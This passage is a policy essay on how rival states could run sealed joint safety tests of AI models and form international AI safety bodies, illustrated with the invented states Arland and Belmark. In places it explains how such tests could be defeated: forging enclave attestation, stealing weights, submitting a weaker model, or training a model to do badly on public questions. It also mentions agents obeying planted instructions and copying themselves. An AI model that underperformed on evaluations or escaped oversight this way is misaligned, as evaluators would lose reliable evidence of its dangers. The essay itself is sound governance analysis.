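The American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, but query counts can't justify that claim because they don't measure how much a model improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accused and supports export controls. But the evidence for the basic risk doesn't depend on their accounts. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned a significant amount from only summaries of a stronger model's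 reasoning, which some companies show users instead of the full text.

If answers alone can teach a rival's model, a joint test that lets the rival ask questions needs limits. The size of the risk depends on the test. A test of 200 questions, each asked 50 times because the answers vary, would produce 10,000 exchanges. That is a fifteenth of the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and less than a thousandth of the total for the three companies. So few exchanges would be a poor way to copy a model's general abilities, and a rival could probably reach a released model through resellers anyway.

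Testing an unreleased model, or a version without its usual safeguards, is more dangerous because the rival can't get that model's answers elsewhere. The partners could cap the number of questions, restrict the subject, and require testers to delete the answers. One common defence, which the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, is to subtly alter a model's replies to users suspected of training a copy on them. That would ruin a safety test, which needs the model's real answers. The company would have to exempt the tester's account, making it more useful to anyone who wanted to copy the model.

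### A joint test of dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose Arland and Belmark, the two invented rivals with the hydrophones, both fear that an AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. An Arland company has an unreleased model. Biologists in Belmark have written 200 secret questions about the hardest steps. The two governments agree that a model that answers at least 40% correctly is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The company's model answers 114 correctly, or 57%.

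| Arrangement | What Belmark sees | What Arland sees |
|---|---|---|
| Arland shares the weights | The whole model, to keep, copy and retrain | Only what Belmark chooses to report |
| Belmark sends questions to the model | Every answer, including the dangerous ones | All 200 questions, in the company's records |
| Both see only an agreed result | "Above the limit" | "Above the limit" |

If Arland shares the weights, Belmark can run the test at home without revealing its questions. But it can also use the model for anything else. Safeguards that developers train into a model give little protection, because anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards with more training. Arland can't take the weights back if relations worsen.

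Sending questions reveals sensitive information to both sides. Belmark's testers collect detailed answers on a dangerous subject, which they could read or use for distillation. Arland's company learns which steps Belmark's experts consider hardest, which might help a weapons programme. In this case, the state with the weaker AI industry may have as much to hide as the state with the stronger one.

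An agreed result reveals much less, though the two sides still have to choose what to report. The exact score would tell Belmark something about the unreleased model's general capability, since Ren and colleagues found an 87.5% correlation between general capability and knowledge useful for biological weapons. A result for each question would show Belmark where the model could help a weapon-maker. Reporting only "above the limit" would show just that the model got at least 80 questions right.

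Arland and Belmark have to fix the limit before the test, as the designers of warhead information barriers did, so that neither can work out the exact score by changing the limit between runs.

However, a bare result is only as good as the scoring behind it, and Wang and colleagues found several ways that scoring goes wrong. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model whether recorded actions by AI agents were unsafe, and 52.7% of them were. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. The benchmark's main measure, F1, combines those two figures:

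F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Two other benchmarks had problems that could hide a danger. One measured whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read, but its scoring program could use as few as 39% of some models' answers. The other counted a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. If Arland's model wrote its answers in an unexpected format, the scoring program might mark them all wrong and report that the model was below the limit. Someone reading the answers would notice at once, but in this arrangement nobody reads them. Arland and Belmark would have to test the scoring program openly beforehand, on public models with known results.

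### Secure computing environments

The most direct way to produce only a score is to run the test inside a computer that neither side can look into. Some processors can encrypt the memory a program uses, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. This protected area is often called a secure enclave.

Engineers from Arland and Belmark would first review the test program together and calculate its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. They would start the program in the enclave, where the processor signs a message giving the fingerprint of what it is running, a step called attestation. Arland sends its encrypted weights and Belmark sends its encrypted questions. Each side releases its decryption key only if the fingerprint matches the one the engineers calculated. The program runs the test, reports the result and deletes everything else.

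This resembles a warhead information barrier, but it also protects the inspector's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes that keep test questions private. In one, the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute in 2024, using a small public model and public biology questions in place of secret ones. The test showed that the steps could work together, but the partners were friendly and would have lost nothing if the protection had failed.

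Rivals would have more trouble with the hardware. The main suppliers of suitable processors, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American, so China would have to trust that they had not given the US government secret access. The government hosting the machine could also attack it physically at any time. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. With those keys an attacker could forge the signed message and persuade a partner to send its secrets to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these features to resist physical attacks.

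Arland and Belmark could reduce this risk by keeping the machine in a third country, sealed and guarded jointly. American and Russian officials worked out much of this procedure for plutonium, but nobody has shown that it would stop a state from tampering with a computer chip.

### Outside testers and cryptographic checks

Arland and Belmark could instead hire a third party to see everything and report only the result. This needs little new technology, and the third party's staff can notice a broken scoring program or try a better way of asking the model. The American and British institutes have already tested American companies' unreleased models under agreements that limit what the institutes disclose, but the two governments are allies.

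Both rivals would have to trust the testers' honesty and security. A tester who holds Arland's weights and Belmark's questions is a good target for spies from both countries and from others. Some staff also have to read the answers about pathogens, and they can't unlearn what they read.

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. Before the test, Arland's company could publish a fingerprint of its weights, which would reveal nothing about them but would expose any later change. The company would run the test itself, then produce a zero-knowledge proof that a model with that fingerprint got the reported score. Belmark could check the proof without seeing the weights. Bucknall and colleagues cite published methods for this kind of audit.

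These proofs are slow for large models. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving a single attempt at each of Belmark's 200 questions would take about two days. The best current models are probably much bigger, and testers usually want many attempts.

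Proofs of this kind also protect only the company that runs the model. The company has to see the questions to answer them, so Belmark would have to reveal its secret list. Other cryptographic methods can hide both the model and the questions, but they are even slower. Rivals could avoid the problem by using public questions, but the company could then train its model to answer them badly.

None of these methods proves that Arland's company submitted the right model. It could submit a weaker one, get a result below the limit and release the stronger one. Comparing fingerprints would catch this only if Belmark could also check the weights of the released model, which runs on the company's own computers. Belmark would need continuing access to those computers, much as the IAEA planned to keep inspecting plutonium after the first measurement.

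The partners also can't be sure that the test brought out everything the model knows. Testers usually improve their questions by reading the answers and trying again, which they can't do if the system hides the answers. Belmark's testers could practise on a public model first, but the techniques that work on it may not work on Arland's model.

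## How an AI safety research body could admit rivals

Sealed tests of AI models need an organiser, and the United States and China have no joint laboratory that could fill that role. Researchers, think tanks and AI companies have proposed several international bodies for AI research. Some would build powerful AI and others would only study its safety, and this difference largely determines how much a rival could learn by joining.

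### Proposals to build AI together

The most gradual plan comes from Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants a small coalition of companies and countries to start by making chips and data centres secure. The members would then work together on safety research before pooling their resources to train AI beyond human level.

The United States would lead. The rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would join early to help with security, and so would Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to making chips. China would join later, but Brundage warns that the question of its membership "can't be postponed for too long", because China is strong in AI and Taiwan is central to chip production.

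Members would increase their commitments in small steps, so that nobody takes a large risk at once. For example, one company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. Brundage would also try dividing the algorithmic secrets among teams, so that a single leaker could reveal only some of them. But he concedes that too much compartmentalization might make it impossible to win outsiders' trust.

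Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, designed a European version for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. The founders would be the EU states and their close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and be limited to lower-security work, such as basic research. Full members might also have to meet standards on democracy and the rule of law, which would keep out China and Russia.

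Unlike the treaties for ITER and the space station, this plan has rules for expelling a member. If a member passed on technology without permission or deliberately obstructed the project, the other members could suspend its vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology and finally expel it.

Forethought, a research organisation, prefers a different model. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies set up a shared system of communications satellites in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but 14 kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. The allies accepted these terms quickly because the agreement was temporary. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. The Soviet Union stayed outside and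 launched its own system, Intersputnik, which remained small.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful human work. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would encrypt the model weights and split them among themselves, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Countries that stopped training advanced models of their own would get cheap access and a share of the equity.

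China would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept this, but the founders would encourage it to join later. Taiwan would not be a founder either, to make it easier for China to join. It is hard to see what influence China would gain, because the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone and to block all the others. Even if China bought all 23% of the equity that the plan offers to later members, it would have less than half as many votes as the United States. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

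### Proposals to study or restrict AI

Chatham House, a London think tank, discusses an institution modelled on CERN that would research AI safety without necessarily building its own models. The institution could produce public goods that companies undersupply, such as auditing tools and tests of model reliability. Chatham House also favours CERN's rule of one vote per state, which it says stops any single member from abusing its position, and cites the suspension of Russia's observer status in 2022. This is weak evidence because Russia, as an observer, had no vote, and its physicists went on working at CERN until late 2024.

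The existing network of AI safety institutes could admit Chinese participants at a lower rank. Shortly before the network first met in November 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested three ranks in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Core members would vote, associate members would join working groups and see some shared material, and observers would contribute to particular projects.

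China could be an associate. If the United States wouldn't accept that, the network could admit Chinese institutions as observers, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or a governance institute at Tsinghua University. Adan and colleagues recommend starting with projects of fixed length, so that any problems would end when the project did. Since they wrote, China has gained a national counterpart to the institutes, so the network could invite that one body instead of choosing among several. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins.

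Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose a coalition led from the first day by two rivals, the United States and China. It would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until developers could proceed safely. Because the two governments don't trust each other, the plan relies heavily on verification.

AI companies have also made proposals in 2026. In May Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support a US-led global body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July Sam Altman, its chief executive, proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international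 forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Two weeks later Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote of a US-led global framework and a "democratic vision for AI", a phrase that fits America's allies better than China.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, also wants an American-led standards body, but one that works with the "international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*. These companies would rather answer to a body led by their own government than to one led by several, so their support for American leadership is unsurprising.

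| Proposal | Purpose | Who starts it | Place for a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Secure AI, make it safe, then build it | The United States, close allies and chip-making states | China joins later |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Build trustworthy AI | EU states and close partners | Full membership only for trusted allies |
| Forethought | Build AGI | Nine allies, with a US majority | China may join, but not as a founder |
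| Adan and colleagues | Share tests and standards | The existing network | Associate or observer places |
| Scher and colleagues | Restrict dangerous AI development | The United States and China | Joint leadership |
| OpenAI | Set global standards | The United States | China as a member, according to Lehane in May |

### The case for starting with allies

A few friendly states can agree faster than a group that includes enemies. Intelsat's founders signed their first agreement two years after the US Congress passed the law behind it. A small group of friendly founders could also learn how its admission rules work before a difficult applicant arrives, which is why Petropoulos and colleagues want some non-EU founders.

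Security is a stronger reason to start with allies. No large AI data centre is yet safe from a determined state, according to Brundage, and a coalition that pooled its secrets before fixing this would probably lose them. If allies build secure data centres first, they can later admit a rival without relying on its promises.

Allies who start without the rival also have something to offer when it joins. The best precedent is the International Space Station, because Russia joined a project that already had money, partners and rules.

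The strongest objection to admitting rivals later is that they may never be admitted. The founders write the rules to suit themselves, and a rival can join only if the founders consent. The space station's partners admitted Russia but never admitted China. China also needs an invitation less than Russia did in 1993. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Brundage expects that China may compete more directly in chips within several years, so it would probably make fewer concessions to be admitted as time passes. Forethought acknowledges that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict.

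Waiting to admit rivals would also limit what a safety research body could learn. Some of the most advanced models that could cause an accident are Chinese, and allies working alone would learn little about how Chinese developers test them.

### The case for including rivals from the start

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues for starting with China now and keeping the agenda small. Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and the two would compare methods of testing for dangerous abilities. Neither would have to trust the other. If Chinese officials claim to take a risk seriously, Americans can't simply believe them, but a detailed conversation often reveals whether the officials have thought about it.

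Sheehan suggests sharing a technique if it makes models much safer and only slightly more capable, for example 25% safer and 2% more capable. He adds that China may make the next discovery, and that American officials could learn from how China registers and tests models.

Verification is another promising subject for a narrow agenda. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Western and Chinese researchers, discusses how the two countries could check each other's commitments through oversight, cryptographic proofs or features of the computing infrastructure. It also considers how they could develop these tools together in a way that both trust. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the question is "not whether to cooperate but where".

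A rival that helps write the rules has more reason to follow them. China helped write ITER's rules and is still a member, but it lost its place in Galileo.

The strongest objection to a narrow agenda is that it may leave out whatever is worth doing. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that developers could train a model to help with cyberattacks by using a test designed to measure that ability. Research on how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help developers with few chips, including Chinese developers. If the partners remove every such subject, they may be left with only definitions and general principles.

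Sheehan's 25% and 2% don't answer this objection, because nobody can measure either figure reliably before sharing the technique, but they do illustrate why a small leak can be worth accepting. The 2024 meeting in Geneva is also a problem for his view. The Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted relief from chip controls, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Sheehan rejects any trade of chips for safety because he thinks a government that tests its models only as a concession will do it badly. He is probably right, but his position rules out offering what China seemed to want most.

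The choice between these positions depends largely on what the body does. A body that trains advanced models has good reason to begin with allies, because its weights could be stolen. A laboratory that only studies safety can admit a rival earlier, as long as it holds nothing that would be disastrous to lose.

Some critics oppose building a joint research body. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, and that governments should first agree on a treaty of red lines, then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But an inspectorate needs instruments that both sides accept, and the lack of such instruments delayed the 1974 limit on nuclear tests for years.

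### An illustrative design

This illustrative design combines parts of the five cases, and no government has proposed it. Nine states set up a joint laboratory: the invented rivals Arland and Belmark, three allies of Arland, one ally of Belmark, and three neutral states, one of which is the host. The laboratory trains no advanced models and stores no model weights. It does three kinds of work under different rules.

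| | Open programme | Project groups | Sealed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A shared definition of an AI incident; scoring software that anyone can try on public models | A tool that detects an AI agent copying itself to other computers | Whether an unreleased model exceeds an agreed limit on dangerous biological knowledge |
| Who takes part | All members | Members that sign up for that project | The state whose company made the model and the state that wrote the questions |
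| What they receive | Everything, as does the public | A free licence to the project's results for safety work | "Above the limit" or "below the limit" |
| What stays secret | Nothing | Each partner's background knowledge | The weights, the questions and the answers |
| How it ends | Renews every five years unless a member gives six months' notice or the others vote to expel it | After three years, unless every partner signs again | After one year, unless both states sign again |
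| Borrowed from | CERN | ITER, and the fixed-length projects of Adan and colleagues | Warhead information barriers |

*Entry terms.* Members pay in money, according to national income, and no member pays more than a fifth of the budget. In-kind contributions would tie members more closely, as on the space station, but they would let a departing member take away a part that nobody else could make. A member can join the open programme by signing and paying. To take part in sealed tests, it must also have a law that requires its companies to submit their models. Each member keeps its own export controls, and the agreement does not cover chip sales.

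Unlike ITER, the laboratory never obliges a member to license background knowledge, so a partner could help develop a tool that is useless without a secret it refuses to share. To prevent this, every partner in a project group declares before the work begins whether the result will depend on its background knowledge. If the result will depend on knowledge the partner won't license, the group looks for another method or drops the project.

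The licence covers only safety work, but nobody can stop a company in Belmark from using the tool's ideas for something else. Arland should therefore join a project only if it could tolerate such use. The four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify are a reasonable checklist for this decision.

The laboratory would judge scientists by their employer, not their nationality, as CERN did. It would itself employ the staff of the open programme and hire people of any nationality. Members could send named specialists to the project groups for up to three years, but during that time the specialists could not work for a military laboratory or a team that trains commercial models. During a sealed test, one engineer from each side would have to be present whenever anybody opened the machine.

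The three-year limit reduces what visitors learn but can't prevent them from learning, because they will work with their partners every day.

*Voting.* Each state has one vote, and major decisions need six of the nine votes, so neither rival can block a budget alone. Changing what a sealed test reports requires the consent of both states involved, because otherwise a majority could vote to reveal one member's secrets to another.

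Expelling a member requires votes from six of the other eight. Arland and its allies could remove Belmark with the support of two neutral states, but Belmark could remove Arland only if its own ally, all three neutral states and one of Arland's allies agreed. Belmark would notice this imbalance before signing and could ask for a different mix of founders, but any list that satisfied it might be unacceptable to Arland.

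The open programme continues unless somebody acts to end it, since little sensitive information can leak from it. The project groups and tests are more sensitive, so they run for fixed terms and stop unless everybody involved renews them. A government that has become nervous about its partner can therefore end their joint work by doing nothing. The convention is provisional, like Intelsat's first agreement, and the members have to renegotiate it after five years.

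A departing member keeps its licences to everything its project groups had produced by then, and the other members keep their licences to what it contributed. Everyone must keep protecting confidential material, as on the space station. The departing member loses its vote, its place in new projects and its access to the buildings. Its scientists can stay if they find another employer within a year.

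### When a member starts a war

If Belmark invades a neighbour, Arland can call off any sealed test immediately and let its agreements on testing run out within a year. It can also withdraw its staff from shared projects, whose agreements end within three years. It can do all this without any other state's permission, an option ITER's members don't have with Russia.

Expelling Belmark from the laboratory takes longer. Six of the other eight must vote for it, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, as it did in CERN's vote on JINR. If two of the neutral states buy Belmark's oil and abstain, Belmark stays. The damage would be small, since the open programme gives Belmark nothing it couldn't read elsewhere, but the laboratory's name would appear beside Belmark's, and scientists might refuse to sign papers together.

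The rules would work much worse if Arland were the invader. Its three allies would be unlikely to help remove it, and the other five states couldn't do so without at least one of them. The neutral states might then leave in protest. A rule suspending any member that invaded another country would look fairer, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as an invasion.

The war would also end the sealed tests just when both sides had the strongest reason to rush models into use. Arland and Belmark can both manage without the tests, so they lack the mutual dependence that kept the space station's partners together.

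### When a member copies models

Suppose Arland discovers that a Belmark company, working outside the joint laboratory, has used thousands of false accounts to copy an Arland model from its answers. Belmark denies it and calls the technique ordinary, as China did in 2026. The convention punishes only copying through the laboratory and leaves the rest to Arland's courts and export controls, because otherwise any accusation could stop the joint work. This may be sensible, but Arland's legislators might not accept it. The spying charges of 1999 helped end even the harmless parts of the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories.

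Suppose a visiting engineer from Belmark tampers with the sealed machine to steal the weights of the model inside. Arland stops the tests that day, and engineers from the neutral states examine the machine. The members can then suspend Belmark's vote, cut off its access or expel it, which is the sequence Petropoulos and colleagues propose.

The design has worked if the theft failed, but if it succeeded, expelling Belmark can't recover the weights, and Belmark might think a copy of Arland's best model was worth losing its seat. The laboratory keeps no weights between tests, which limits the loss to one model, but one may be enough to make the theft worthwhile. These rules apply only if someone notices the theft.

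Arland could reduce the risk by submitting older models first, because their weights are worth less to a thief. The partners could then find out whether the machine works, but they would learn little about the danger of a new model, which is what the machine was built to assess. Testing should probably start with models that anybody can download, move on to older secret ones, and include new ones only if the machine has survived serious attempts by both sides to break into it.

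### When a member leaves to build its own body

Belmark gives six months' notice and founds a second laboratory with its ally and one of the neutral states. It loses almost nothing by leaving, because it keeps its licences and its scientists keep what they have learned. The founders could have copied ITER's exit payment, but Belmark would have been unlikely to sign a convention under which it could owe billions for leaving a laboratory its rival might dominate.

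The scientific loss may be modest. Both laboratories can use the published tests, and they can sign an agreement to exchange staff, as CERN and JINR did in the Cold War. If they keep using the same definition of an AI incident, each will still understand the other's warnings. But Arland loses the sealed tests of Belmark's models, which gave it its only direct evidence, before release, of what those models can do.

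Six states now remain, four of them Arland and its allies, so Arland's group has a two-thirds majority on its own. The two neutral states could lose every vote, which leaves them little reason to stay. The founders could have prevented this by requiring every major decision to have the support of at least one neutral state, though that would work only as long as any neutral states stayed.

Losing Arland would harm the laboratory more, assuming that Arland has the stronger AI companies. Its departure is a realistic possibility, since the United States has already stopped backing the International AI Safety Report. The report could go on without American support, but a laboratory that tests unreleased models can't carry on in the same way without the country that makes most of them.

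### When companies refuse access

A government may remain committed to the joint laboratory and still fail to get its companies to share their models. Chatham House expects a public safety body would rarely control the most capable models and would depend on what commercial developers chose to share. Adan and colleagues advise against giving the whole network of institutes access to unreleased models. Companies cooperate with the British and American institutes partly because those governments have power over them, which the network lacks.

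The design therefore requires each member to compel its companies, but Arland's parliament may refuse to pass the law. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared what American AI leaders wanted at home. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency with the power from the start to block a model's release, while Hassabis favoured a standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews. Such an agency would help Arland keep its promise, which would depend on the companies' goodwill if reviews were voluntary.

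Voluntary cooperation has a poor record even between companies in one country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, without having to share unreleased ones. The American government has floated the idea that American and Chinese developers should "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. But companies that can't agree to test one another's products are unlikely to show them to a foreign rival.

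Governments also need staff who can use the access they get. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the two leaders will have "a channel rather than a process" if they endorse talks but their agencies can't evaluate models and follow up.

If Arland's companies refuse, the open programme and most of the project groups can continue, because researchers can develop and try their methods on models that anybody can download, but the sealed tests will have no models to examine. If American companies refused, China would also have a good reason to leave, because the laboratory would examine Chinese models in detail and the best American ones hardly at all. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, while the leading American developers keep theirs secret.
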